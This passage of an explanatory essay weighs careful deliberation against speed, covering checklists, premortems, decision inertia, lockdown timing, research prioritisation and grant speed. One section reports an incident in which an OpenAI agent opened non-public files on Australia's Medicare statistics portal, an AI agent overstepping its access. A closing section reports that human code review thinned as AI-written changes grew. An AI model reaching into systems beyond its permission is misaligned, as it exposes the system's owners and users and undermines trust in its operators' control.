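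The Ontario study's margin of error runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so the checklists may have had some effect. A 20% reduction would be well worth a few minutes per operation. The study does rule out anything like the near-halving in the eight hospitals.

The gap may exist because the first study overestimated the benefit, or because Ontario's hospitals were already safer and the checklist had fewer mistakes left to catch. Many of Ontario's surgical teams may also have ticked the boxes without having the conversations. The hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but that only shows that somebody filled in the form. We can't tell from the two studies how much each explanation contributed.

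The founder trials also suggest that a practice does much more for people who really adopt it than for people who are only taught it. Research assistants scored how scientifically each founder made decisions, on a scale from 0 to 5, and the training raised the average score by only 0.32. Camuffo and colleagues estimate that a full point would raise the chance of abandoning a project by 28 percentage points. This estimate assumes that the training affected founders only by changing that score, which is hard to check.

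A manager who makes premortems compulsory should therefore expect smaller benefits than the experiments found. A busy team could easily spend twenty minutes reading out harmless reasons for failure, leave the plan unchanged, and record that it had held a premortem. The number of plans that changed afterwards would be a better sign that the practice is working.

### Does thorough analysis help firms?

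Management scholars have argued for decades about a much broader version of this question. Their debate is about decision comprehensiveness, which is how extensively a firm's top executives gather and analyse information before making strategic decisions. Daniel Forbes reviewed the debate in *Reconsidering the strategic implications of decision comprehensiveness* (2007).

Forbes looked at nine studies published since 1990 and found that they didn't consistently show whether thorough analysis matters more in fast-changing markets or in stable ones. Those who think it matters more in fast-changing markets argue that managers in a stable market already know from experience what works. Those who think it matters less there argue that information goes out of date while managers are still collecting it, and that delay harms them more.

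He thinks part of the trouble is that most of these studies measured how well the firm performed instead of how good its decisions were. New regulations can ruin a firm that decided well. Performance can also affect how much a firm analyzes, just as it can affect how fast it decides. And in a "changing" market, managers might lack information, or they might have plenty but disagree about what it means. Collecting more information helps more with the first problem than with the second.

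*Method in the madness*, a meta-analysis by Samba, Tabesh and colleagues (2021), found that firms that analysed decisions more thoroughly tended to get better results. But Samba and colleagues concluded that this link probably came from how researchers had measured results, often by asking managers for their opinion. A manager who is proud of the firm may well rate both its analysis and its results highly. They also concluded that it made little difference whether a study left a suitable gap between measuring the analysis and measuring the results.

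Miller and McKee (2021), in *Decision comprehensiveness and the outcomes of firms*, reject both conclusions. They call the meta-analysis generally well conducted but say its interpretation of some data is wrong, and their new findings suggest that managers' opinions don't explain the link. They also think timing matters, which is plausible because a careful decision to build a factory can't raise profits until the factory is running.

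The two groups agree that the correlation appears in the data but disagree about whether it reflects a real difference in performance. If Miller and McKee are right, thorough firms perform somewhat better, though this wouldn't show that the analysis caused it. We also can't infer much about delay from the dispute, because a firm can be thorough and quick, as Eisenhardt's fast teams were.

### When quick judgments deserve trust

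One objection to these procedures is that experts often judge well without them. An experienced firefighter may order a crew out of a building moments before the floor collapses, and chess grandmasters often find the best move in seconds. If an expert's first answer is usually as good as the answer after a day of scoring, the scoring isn't worth the time.

Kahneman and Klein had spent their careers on opposite sides of this argument. Kahneman studied how confident professionals go wrong, and Klein studied fire commanders and others whose instincts were excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to work out why they had reached such different views, and found that they mostly agreed. Intuition deserves trust when two conditions hold:

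- The situation contains regular cues, so that similar signs tend to lead to similar results.
- The person has had long practice with those cues, and quick, clear feedback on whether each judgment was right.

Firefighting and chess largely meet both conditions, but picking individual shares and predicting politics years ahead do not, however much experience someone has. Kahneman and Klein also warn that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their judgment is right, because people can be just as confident where there was nothing reliable to learn.

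The same person can meet the conditions for one part of a job but not for another. A senior AI safety researcher has probably seen hundreds of experiments go wrong, usually within days, so her hunch that a surprising result is a bug deserves a lot of weight. She may have chosen only five or six research agendas in her career, and waited years for ambiguous evidence about each. Her hunch about which agenda will matter most is much less trustworthy, even if it feels the same to her.

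This answers the objection for some decisions, but it doesn't prove that careful procedures do better on the rest. Where the cues are weak, analysis may not help much either. Kahneman and Klein argued that simple formulas often beat experts in such cases, partly because a formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs. This is also a reason to prefer quick practices there. Averaging five private rankings takes little time and makes the choice more consistent, whereas the team could easily learn nothing useful from a month of study.

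### Comparing the costs with the benefits

When a project has a fixed deadline, it is easy to calculate how much a practice must raise productivity to make up for the time it takes. The five researchers have 26 weeks, or 130 working days. A practice that takes t days breaks even if it makes the remaining time more productive by a fraction t/(130 − t). The table applies this formula to the four practices they could use, with rough guesses for the time each would take.

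| Practice | Time | Gain needed to break even | Measured benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private rankings | 1 hour | 0.1% | More accurate averages, on forecasting tasks |
| Premortem | 2 hours | 0.2% | Better lists of risks; fewer errors in short field tasks |
| Scoring the options in parts | 1 day | 0.8% | None for strategic decisions; better predictions in hiring |
| Stating and testing a hypothesis | 2 weeks | 8.3% | 10 points more founders abandoning projects; higher revenue |

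Weak evidence is enough to justify the first two practices, because they need to help only a little to be worth the time. A premortem that saved the team one wasted day in every four projects would save at least as much time as it took. The case for a day of structured scoring is weaker but still fairly good, unless the team already agrees on what to do.

Testing has the best evidence of these practices but also takes the longest, so it is the only one where the size of the benefit really matters. Suppose the founders' result carried over exactly to research teams, and testing made a team about 10 percentage points more likely to drop an agenda that should be dropped. If dropping the agenda halfway through saved 65 working days, the expected saving would be about six and a half days. That would easily justify a day spent writing down what result would make the team stop, but it wouldn't by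 itself justify two weeks of testing. The tests would also have to be useful in other ways, for instance because they were the first experiments the team had to run anyway.

These time estimates also hold only if the meeting ends on time and the team doesn't reopen the decision. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used premortems on government strategy, warn that some participants may use one to water down a plan, or drag the process out in a futile effort to remove every risk. If a two-hour premortem reopens the choice of agenda for another month, it has taken the team a month.

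## When does deliberation become paralysis?

Deliberation becomes paralysis when its benefit no longer justifies the delay. People seldom notice when they pass that point, because comparing options feels much the same after many hours as it does after a few. They are more likely to pass it when the options are nearly equal, when they fear blame for choosing wrongly, when nobody is clearly in charge, or when they keep asking for information that couldn't change the choice. But some decisions come late for other reasons, such as nobody knowing there was a decision to make.

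### Near-equal options

People can spend a long time on close choices even though little depends on which option they pick. Suppose one choice is between options worth 10 and 9, and another is between options worth 10 and 2. If a minute's thought raises the chance of picking the better option by 20 percentage points in either, it gains 0.2 in the close choice (0.2 × 1) and 1.6 in the other (0.2 × 8). Close choices are usually harder too, so the minute would probably gain even less there. Someone with many choices to make and limited time should hurry through the close ones.

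*Irrational time allocation in decision-making* (Oud and colleagues, 2016) found that people spent too long on choices between nearly equal options, even when they had an incentive to spend that time where more was at stake. When the researchers cut off decisions that took too long, people divided their time better.

The cut-off matters because taking longer over close choices isn't necessarily a mistake. People have to think for a while before they can tell that two options are close. Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2009), in *The allocation of time in decision-making*, asked people to make 27 choices between rewards at different times. A model in which people use their time optimally explained 54% of the variation in average decision times. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2018) also show, for risky choices, that a model of rational choice can produce longer decisions when the options are close.

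Oud and colleagues found that people did better with a time limit. If people had already been dividing their time as well as they could, the limit should not have helped, because they could have stopped at the same moment without it. The improvement is therefore better evidence of wasted time than slow decisions alone would be, though it comes from small choices in an experiment. A limit on a real decision would help only if it left enough time for useful thinking and people had something better to do with the time they saved.

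Two other experiments suggest that extra time can do little good. In one, from *Decision making: rational or hedonic?*, 60 people rated 50 items for pleasantness and later chose among them. The experimenters told half of them to hurry. The hurried group scored 42.8 and the others 40.0, on a scale where 30 was chance and 50 meant always choosing the most pleasant items. The unhurried group didn't necessarily choose worse, though, because they may have been considering something besides pleasure.

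In *Humans utilize sensory evidence of others’ intended action to make online decisions*, people had to reach for a target while an opponent was also choosing one. When they had more time, they more often failed to reach any target. The researchers suggest that some people waited too long for evidence of what the opponent would do.

### Fear of blame

When every option looks bad, people may fail to commit to any of them, even though waiting is worse. Psychologists who study the emergency services call this decision inertia. In *Decision Inertia in Critical Incidents*, Power and Alison (2019) describe people looping between assessing the situation, thinking of options and evaluating them until they have lost the chance to act.

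People stuck in deliberation can be working very hard. In *Decision inertia*, Alison, Power and colleagues (2015) distinguish decision inertia from avoidance, which means putting a choice aside for the time being. A person with decision inertia is still thinking about the choice but has little or no chance of learning anything new.

The University of Liverpool's *How to overcome decision inertia in a crisis* (2019) gives the Grenfell Tower fire in London as an example. Fire officials could leave residents in their flats, where they might die, or tell them to get out, in which case some might die on the way. In hindsight, the officials took too long to tell people to leave, and 72 people died. But the paper also says they took too long to realise that the fire was out of control, which is a different problem. An officer who believes the crew can contain a fire has no reason to order an evacuation,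 so inertia begins only when the officer knows the fire is out of control and still can't decide what to do.

Fear of blame can make it harder to commit to a decision. An officer who orders an evacuation may have to answer for every death during it, while one who asks for another report has not yet done anything that looks wrong. The risk of doing harm is a good reason to deliberate longer, but blame falls only on the decision-maker, so a commander who fears it may wait longer than the people in danger would want.

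For *Redundant Deliberation About Negative Consequences* (2017), Power and Alison interviewed 31 British police, fire and ambulance commanders about what made their decisions difficult. They link inertia to continuing to think about possible bad consequences after it has stopped being useful. Waiting may not protect commanders from blame, because according to Alison and colleagues, critics of the emergency services repeatedly complain about failures to act rather than errors of judgment.

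### A simulated air crash

Alison and colleagues based their 2015 study on a two-day training exercise in which two aeroplanes collided over a city, one hitting a residential tower and the other a power station. The 194 participants came from 14 agencies, including the police, fire service, military and local authority, and all had experience and might have to respond to such a disaster in real life. Senior commanders shared one room, while each agency's support staff worked in a separate room. People in different rooms communicated through written messages, which they labelled as seeking information, making a decision or taking an action.

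Agencies sent an average of about 56 messages seeking information, 30 about decisions and 16 about actions. They sent about twice as many messages about their own agency as about others.

Five experts who had not taken part then reviewed the scenario and identified six issues that the agencies needed to handle together. The researchers checked each issue for three barriers to action: no deadline, more than two agencies involved, and no clear direction from the senior commanders.

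| Issue | No deadline | More than two agencies | No clear direction | Messages within an agency | Messages between agencies | Share between agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing resources | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34 | 8 | 19% |
| Sorting and moving casualties | Yes | Yes | Yes | 14 | 10 | 42% |
| Restoring communications | No | Yes | Yes | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Choosing a reception centre | Yes | No | No | 9 | 13 | 59% |
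| Evacuating people from the smoke | No | Yes | Yes | 8 | 12 | 60% |
| Handing control to the local authority | Yes | No | No | 4 | 14 | 78% |

Agencies mostly discussed their own affairs on only two issues, the two with all three barriers. The fire service asked about its stocks of foam, and the ambulance service asked how it was coping with its ordinary work. The agencies exchanged some information about casualties but failed to coordinate their work at the scene.

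Clear direction seemed to help. The senior commanders said the local authority should organise a reception centre, so it took charge and began working with the other agencies. Alison and colleagues suggest that people in a large group feel less responsible for the outcome and can "hide in the crowd". Everyone can then keep asking questions while assuming somebody else will decide.

This is weak evidence about causes, as Alison and colleagues partly acknowledge. Issues with more barriers had fewer messages between agencies, but the correlation was −0.54 across only six issues and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). The four issues that involved more than two agencies were also the four that lacked clear direction, so the study can't separate the effects of these two barriers. The reception centre and the handover had no deadline either, so a missing deadline didn't cause trouble by itself.

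The study also counted messages and didn't measure how late each decision was. Participants may have asked so many questions partly because they thought the message system was meant for questions.

It's also unclear from message counts how much of the information-seeking was redundant. An ambulance service can't offer vehicles to other agencies until it knows how many are free. The senior commanders asked about the direction and intensity of the smoke, and the answers could well have changed whom they evacuated.

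### A week's delay in March 2020

During an epidemic, the harm from delay can grow while people deliberate. In November 2025, the independent UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its report on government decisions during the pandemic. Its chair, Baroness Hallett, concluded that the response of the UK's four governments was often "too little, too late" (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025).

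By 13 March 2020 it was clear that there were several times more cases than the government had thought, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. On 16 March the government advised people to keep their distance and isolate, and on 23 March it imposed a mandatory lockdown. The Inquiry says the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and cites modelling suggesting that this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July. The British Medical Association's *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds* puts that at 48% of the deaths in the first wave.

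A simple calculation shows why a week can matter so much. Suppose infections double every 3.5 days until lockdown and then fall at the same rate whenever the lockdown begins. A seven-day delay allows two more doublings, so the fall starts from four times as many infections and the whole wave is four times as large. Locking down a week earlier would then prevent 75% of the deaths. If infections double every d days, the share prevented is:

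1 − 2^(−7/d)

The 48% from the modelling is lower, and corresponds to infections doubling about every 7.4 days. One likely reason is that people were already changing their behaviour that week, partly because of the advice on 16 March. A mandatory lockdown would have replaced those precautions, so its benefit would have been smaller than if people had been taking none.

The estimate of 23,000 depends on how quickly infections were growing that week, which was hard to measure when the UK was doing so little testing, and on how much a legal order would have added to voluntary caution. It also counts deaths only up to 1 July. A smaller first wave would have left more people without immunity, so some of those deaths might only have been delayed.

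These criticisms could change the estimate a lot without showing that the delay was harmless. Even if infections had been doubling only every two weeks, the same formula gives 29% fewer deaths, or about 14,000 of the roughly 48,000. The benefit would disappear only if infections had already stopped growing by about 16 March.

The delay probably also ruled out some milder options. The Inquiry thinks that if restrictions had begun when there were fewer cases, the mandatory lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. It rejects the criticism that the governments were wrong to impose a lockdown at all.

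Not all of this was paralysis, though. The Inquiry blames the slow start on a lack of information and urgency, limited testing, misleading assurances from the health department, and a widespread belief that the UK was well prepared. Better information in February might have led to a faster decision in March.

The autumn of 2020 looks more like paralysis, because by then the governments had been through one wave. The Welsh Government was advised on 5 October that it needed more restrictions, but waited 18 days to begin a two-week lockdown. In England, the Inquiry criticised weak restrictions and the "oscillation" of the prime minister, Boris Johnson, as quoted by Garden Court North Chambers, which represents bereaved families, in *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes*. But a government can also hesitate because ministers disagree or dislike the advice, not just because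 they are still considering it.

When the Delta variant arrived in 2021, all four governments delayed lifting restrictions so that more people could get vaccinated first. The Inquiry says they had learned from the earlier lockdowns. Waiting helped this time because each week gave more people protection before they mixed again, whereas delay in March 2020 had given the virus more time to spread.

### The Medicare notification

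On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI doesn't seem to have known about the breach for much of those three months, so indecision probably doesn't explain the whole delay.

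Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages released in parliament that November to give a more detailed timeline. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. If the team found it at about that time, roughly 55 of the 84 days had passed before anyone at the company could deliberate about what to tell Australia. Better monitoring might have shortened that period, but faster decisions could not have. The 29 days after that are harder to explain.

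Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, as reported in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. In September, OpenAI had already attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

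Kwon also said that OpenAI had treated the breach as a technical matter and that in hindsight it should have contacted government officials directly, according to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*, which cites The Guardian. This technical view of the breach may explain why OpenAI sent its warning to an email address for security tips from the public.

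Both explanations are OpenAI's own, not findings by the parliamentary committee, and neither says how the company's staff spent those 29 days. Staff may have been investigating throughout, waiting for someone to approve the message, or working through a backlog, since OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of similar incidents. Only some of these would count as deliberating for too long.

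If OpenAI was mostly gathering facts, it probably could have sent a warning much sooner. It had to confirm that the breach was real, because false alarms waste the recipient's time. But most other facts would have affected the warning's content, not whether to send it. When OpenAI did write, it said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, but Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, needed to know about the hole in its portal either way.

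Meanwhile, the portal stayed online, and someone else could have found the same weakness. Kwon agreed that the breach might not have come to light without OpenAI's email. He told the hearing that OpenAI had learned it was better to warn people even when it had only partial information. The company says it now notifies those affected immediately and sends regular updates.

The Australian government also had delays. Services Australia noticed the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office found out on 19 September, nine days after the email. A weekend and several layers of management account for part of that delay, and officials also spent time checking the report. It was sensible to check before taking a public service offline, but they could have told other parts of the government in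 the meantime.

### How to tell them apart

For the first few days, useful deliberation and paralysis can look identical, because both produce meetings and documents. Asking people what finding would change their choice makes the two easier to tell apart. If the deliberation is useful, they can usually name one and say roughly when they expect it. The five researchers might say that they will drop their favourite agenda if no AI company would use the results, and that they expect two companies to reply by Thursday. If they say only that they want to understand the field better, they may have no particular decision in mind.

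If the companies aren't interested and the researchers drop the agenda on Thursday, the question was useful. If they instead decide to ask three more companies, and then find a reason to doubt those answers too, they are probably in the loop that Power and Alison describe. An outsider could check this by comparing the notes from successive meetings. If the same objections recur without new evidence, another meeting is unlikely to settle them.

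New evidence should leave a ranking of research agendas unchanged if the researchers were right from the start, but if this has happened several times, they could probably have stopped earlier. It's a worse sign if they agree on the ranking and still won't commit, particularly if they now talk mainly about how they would defend the choice to a funder. Some concern about the funder is reasonable, since losing the money would end the project, but more research on the agendas won't remove it.

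It also helps to check whether waiting will eliminate any options. If a collaborator is about to take another job or an AI company is about to start training its next model, some options will soon disappear. But waiting may be worthwhile, even if everyone is impatient, when new results are due next week and nothing will be lost before then.

A final check is to ask who will decide and when. If each of the five researchers names a different person, the delay may have little to do with how hard the choice is. A missing date is weaker evidence, because a team with a clear leader can work well without a set date, as the local authority did when it organised the reception centre.

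A team has probably deliberated for too long if it can't say what it is waiting for, keeps returning to the same objections and is losing options. Any one of these signs alone could have an innocent explanation. They are also easier to see in hindsight, when everyone knows which information didn't matter, and nobody seems to have tested how well they predict which decisions will come too late.

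## Does speed help or harm research?

Speed helps research when people get results sooner and can drop bad ideas early. It harms research when they rush to beat a rival and skip work that would have made the result reliable. The case for speed rests mostly on advice from experienced researchers, while the best evidence of harm comes from a large study of structural biology.

### Fast experiments, careful conclusions

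Neel Nanda works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside an AI model, and has supervised more than 20 papers. In a 2025 guide, he recommends prioritising, moving fast and truth-seeking, by which he means actively looking for reasons a result might be wrong. The last two seem to conflict, since looking for errors takes time.

Nanda wants researchers to move fast by shortening the feedback loop, not just by working long hours or cutting corners. The feedback loop is the time between having an idea for an experiment and seeing the result. To shorten it, they can try the idea on a small model first, train on a little data, and run a crude experiment before one that takes weeks. Researchers usually start a project confused, and what they try next depends on what they have just seen, so they can't make up for a slow loop by running everything at once.

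He is also worried about false results. He estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because their authors weren't sceptical enough. Often there was a simple, boring explanation for what they saw, and they never tested it.

Nanda reconciles speed with scepticism by applying different standards at different stages of a project. While researchers are exploring a problem, believing something false for a few days does little harm, provided they keep trying to disprove it. They can learn a lot from one example. The greater danger is getting attached to the first plausible explanation, because the right one is probably something nobody has thought of yet.

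Once researchers have a hypothesis worth testing, he wants them to use numbers instead of anecdotes, pick examples at random, and seriously consider rival explanations. By the time they write up the work, they may know enough to justify a slow experiment that settles the question. A researcher could sensibly spend an afternoon on a crude test in March and three weeks on a careful one in June.

Prioritising means checking regularly that the current task is still the best one. Nanda suggests doing this daily if possible, with a longer review each week, and otherwise following the plan without worrying about whether it is the best one. Fifteen minutes a day and an extra hour a week would take about 6% of a 40-hour week, which is worthwhile if it occasionally prevents a month of work on an experiment that no longer matters.

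He warns that different people need opposite advice. Some spend too long on details and should move on sooner, while others wait for a perfect project that doesn't exist. Rushing can also waste time, because sloppy code contains bugs that someone has to find later.

Nobody seems to have tested whether researchers who follow this advice do better, and Nanda says his own field has unusually short feedback loops. Some evidence suggests that trying uncertain ideas helps in other fields. In simulations from *Exploit or Explore?*, a study of how scientific labs divide their resources, the labs would have produced substantially less work and received fewer citations if they hadn't explored. But the simulations depend on a model of how labs choose projects, and they concern what labs try, not how quickly they try it.

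### Ordering the work by how soon it could fail

In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, Jacob Steinhardt (2018) describes a way to save time without working faster. He used to do the easy parts of a project first, then find that the hard part was impossible and have to throw the easy parts away. He now starts with the tasks that give the most information per unit of time, which tend to be quick ones that could well fail.

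Suppose the five researchers choose the agenda on detecting deception. They need a set of test cases, which would take four weeks to build and has a 90% chance of working. They also need an AI company to let them look inside one of its models. Finding out whether a company will agree would take a week, and there is a 60% chance that one will. The project needs both, so it has a 54% chance of getting past these two steps, whichever comes first.

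If the team does one task at a time and builds the test cases first, it spends four weeks on them and, 90% of the time, another week asking for access, for an average of 4.9 weeks (4 + 0.9 × 1). If it asks for access first, it spends one week on that and, 60% of the time, another four weeks building the test cases, for an average of 3.4 weeks (1 + 0.6 × 4). Asking first saves a week and a half on average because the team is less likely to build test cases it can't use.

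A simple rule gives the same answer. Divide each task's chance of failing by the time it takes, and start with the highest result:

(1 − p)/t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time in weeks. Asking for access scores 0.4 and building the test cases scores 0.025. Sorting any number of tasks by this ratio always gives the shortest average time, as long as the tasks are independent and the team learns only at the end of each one whether it has failed. Steinhardt thinks that with more than two tasks this approach would mean comparing every possible order, but under these conditions sorting is enough.

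For tasks that could fail at any moment, Steinhardt prefers to replace the ratio with −ln(p)/t, which can rank tasks differently. In his example, a 30-minute task has a 90% chance of success and a four-hour task has a 40% chance. The ratio puts the short task first, while his version puts the long one narrowly ahead. The order matters little in such close cases, so rough guesses are good enough.

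Researchers can often learn whether a task is feasible without finishing it. For example, before spending weeks preparing a large dataset, they can download a few thousand entries and check whether the data look usable. Steinhardt calls this de-risking, and recommends doing it for every part of a project before completing any of them.

The main danger of failing fast is rejecting a good idea because of a bad test. Suppose a one-day test wrongly rejects 30% of good ideas, while a ten-day test wrongly rejects only 5%. If one idea in ten is good, ten days of quick tests would identify 0.7 good ideas on average, while one slow test would identify about 0.1. Quick tests are much better for a team with plenty of ideas, even though some bad ideas will also pass and need a second look. A team with only one promising idea should be more careful, because a quick test would have a 30% chance of rejecting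 it even if it is good.

Steinhardt is aware of this problem. He points out that a failed experiment rules out only one version of an idea, so he tries to work out why it failed. He also wants a solid argument, not just a feeling, that an approach won't work before he gives up on it. His evidence is his own record. He made little progress for more than a year before adopting this method, and afterwards completed a project every four months on average, though he says other changes helped too.

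### Races to solve protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and upload them to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used the archive to study how scientists behave when they fear that someone else will publish first. They expected important proteins to attract more teams and those teams to hurry more, which would mean that the most important proteins got the worst work.

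Hill and Stein studied 20,434 protein structures, each the first released for its protein. To measure a protein's potential, they predicted how often other papers would cite its structure, using only facts that scientists knew beforehand, including which organism the protein came from and how many papers had already discussed it. The table compares proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with proteins at the 10th, all studied by ordinary university and company labs.

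| What they measured | How they measured it | High-potential proteins compared with low-potential ones |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Whether a second team had already uploaded the same structure when the first team's became public | About 10% were in a race, compared with 6% |
| Haste | Time from the X-ray experiment to the upload | About 2.5 months less, from a typical 1.8 years |
| Quality | An index of how detailed the structure is, how well it fits the data and how few implausible angles it has | 0.7 standard deviations lower |

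If quality follows a bell curve, a typical high-potential structure is worse than roughly three-quarters of the low-potential ones. The archive calculates or checks the quality scores itself, so scientists can't inflate them. The measure of haste is weaker because it excludes the time spent growing protein crystals, which can be the longest part of the work.

Important proteins might be harder to solve. But when Hill and Stein adjusted for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, the difference shrank by only about 10%. They also compared ordinary labs with structural-genomics groups, which receive public money to solve a wide variety of proteins and publish papers on only about a fifth of them. These groups have less reason to race, and they spent slightly longer on high-potential proteins than on others, while ordinary labs spent less time on them.

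The quality of the groups' structures also fell as potential rose, but less steeply. If that smaller fall reflects difficulty alone, competition lowered the quality of ordinary labs' high-potential structures by 0.4 standard deviations. Hill and Stein prefer this estimate, but think it is probably too low because the groups may also compete a little.

The structural-genomics groups also uploaded their structures more than a year sooner on average, and the quality was similar for low-potential proteins and better for high-potential ones. They were faster partly because they rarely waited to write a paper and partly because their proteins tended to be smaller. Still, the quality of their structures suggests that a short project isn't bad in itself. The harm seems to come from spending less time improving the structure, not from skipping other steps.

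Hill and Stein tested the effect of rivalry more directly in a survey experiment. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told each one, at random, that a rival team was either very likely or very unlikely. Those who expected a rival planned to finish in 11 months instead of 17, and to do slightly fewer checks (3.4% less on an index of six). The researchers then surveyed other fields, from ecology to social psychology. Scientists in all of these fields planned to finish sooner if they expected a rival, and in most they planned fewer checks.

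A 3.4% reduction in checks seems small for saving six months, but it may understate the real reduction because people may not like to admit that they would cut corners. Respondents also cut back more on the checks that matter most, such as repeating the main experiment. Only about 8% of the scientists contacted for the wider survey completed it, so those who did may not be typical.

Scientists may also fear being scooped more than they need to. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams that publish first get more attention, but scooped teams are only 2.6% less likely to publish.

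### Can later work repair the damage?

Other scientists eventually recovered about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing by solving the same proteins again, which usually meant starting from scratch with a new crystal. When someone improved a structure, the first improvement came 3.1 years later on average. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971, depending on what each structure costs and which repeats count as repairs.

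Some hurried work is much easier to repair than others. Hill and Stein describe a naturalist who surveyed egg proteins from more than 700 species of bird. If he had published early with 350 species, anyone could have added the rest later without redoing his work. But when AstraZeneca accidentally gave some volunteers half doses in its COVID-19 vaccine trial, probably because of time pressure, correcting the trial would have meant recruiting new people. A team in a hurry can therefore save time most safely on work that someone else can extend.

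Racing would do similar harm in AI safety only if researchers crowd into the same projects, coming second carries a real penalty, and extra time improves the work. Researchers disagree enough about which safety agendas are promising to spread out, although a fashionable topic could still attract several teams at once. A careful evaluation of a model probably does get better with more time, but a new theoretical idea may come in the first week or never.

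AI safety researchers can find some mistakes much sooner than structural biologists can. If a team publishes its code and uses a model that anyone can download, a reader may be able to rerun the experiment the same day. But there is no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank to give each safety result a quality score. Outsiders may be unable to check a result about a company's private model, especially once the company has replaced it. Some mistakes could also go unnoticed because nobody has a reason to look for them. For example, if a crude test makes a good research agenda look hopeless, other teams may avoid that agenda and so not discover that the test was wrong.

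The consequences also depend on who uses the result before somebody corrects it. A company might release a model because it passed a hurried safety test, and a correction six months later would come too late. If corrections took as long as they do for protein structures, people who expect powerful AI within three years couldn't rely on errors being corrected in time.

Structural biologists once had a custom that reduced the pressure. When a team announced that it had crystallised a protein, others usually let it solve the structure without competing. The custom became too hard to enforce as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer. Some journals now promise not to hold it against a paper if a rival has just published a similar result. AI safety teams could try a version of the old custom by announcing what they are working on, but this would help only if others respected the claim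 and the first team finished the work.

### Grants in 48 hours

Researchers often can't start until they have funding, so a slow funder can delay a project more than any decision the researchers make themselves. The economist Tyler Cowen, the technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu launched Fast Grants in April 2020 to shorten that wait for COVID-19 research. They had expected government funders to make decisions in days or even hours, and were surprised to learn that money wasn't readily available, according to a passage quoted in RealKM's *COVID-19 pandemic demonstrates both strength and weakness of science funding models* (2021).

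Applicants needed less than half an hour to fill in the form, and the programme promised decisions within 48 hours. It offered $10,000 to $500,000 for work that could help within six months, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money*, and recipients had to release their papers before peer review. About 4,000 applications arrived in the first week. The programme gave itself more time to review applications in a later round, according to Research Money's *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results*.

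The founders later surveyed the recipients. *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), an extract Cowen published on Marginal Revolution, reports that 32% said the grant had sped up their work by "a few months", and 64% said the work wouldn't have happened without it. One recipient was SalivaDirect, Yale University's spit test for the virus. Its developers couldn't get timely funding from Yale's School of Public Health, although the university had an endowment of more than $30 billion.

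The 64% is good evidence that scientists needed money, but it isn't clear how many of them needed it within 48 hours. Some projects might have gone ahead equally well with a grant that took a month. Recipients also had reason to speak well of a funder they might apply to again, and they couldn't be sure what would have happened otherwise.

The survey also can't show whether the programme chose the right projects. Even if many succeeded, a slower review might have found better ones. Several scientists doubted that such hasty review would produce well-designed studies, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles charities and other groups. Testing the programme's choices would require comparing the results with those of similar applicants who were turned down, or randomly giving some applications a longer review.

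Whether a more careful review is worth the wait depends on how quickly the research loses value. Suppose 60% of projects succeed when a funder takes two days to choose them and 70% succeed when it takes two months. If results lose half their value every six months, roughly as in a pandemic, the delay leaves them worth 79% as much. The slower process then yields an expected value of 0.56 per project (0.7 × 0.79), compared with 0.60 for the faster one. If results take two years to lose half their value, roughly as in much ordinary science, the slower process yields more, at 0.66.

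Few systematic figures exist on how long AI safety funders take to decide. Manifund, a platform that funds AI safety projects among others, emphasises moving money quickly, partly because a grantee who hears a month sooner can often start hiring a month sooner. When Manifund applied to another funder, it waited about five months for a $90,000 grant, although decisions there had usually taken two or three months. Funders also have reasons for caution, because a grant can determine how several people spend most of their working hours. They could still save applicants a lot of time by rejecting hopeless proposals in the first week and keeping the longer review for close calls.

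### When AI does the work

AI can now do much of the work that takes up most of a project, such as writing code and running experiments, so people have far more results to check. Software companies have already had this problem with code review, in which a colleague reads a developer's proposed change before it goes into the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had told its developers to double their output with AI. AI came to write about 90% of the proposed changes. The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

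The company coped mainly by letting more changes skip human review. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. If the 89% also dates from early 2025, the number of changes that no human reviewed grew about ninefold, from 11% of the original volume to 32% of a volume 3.1 times as large.

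Reviewers also approved about twice as many changes without comment. A silent approval could mean that the change was fine or that the reviewer barely looked at it. AI-written changes that people did review took about 20% longer after the first human review to be approved and merged into the code. They didn't need more rounds of review, so extra rework doesn't seem to explain the delay.

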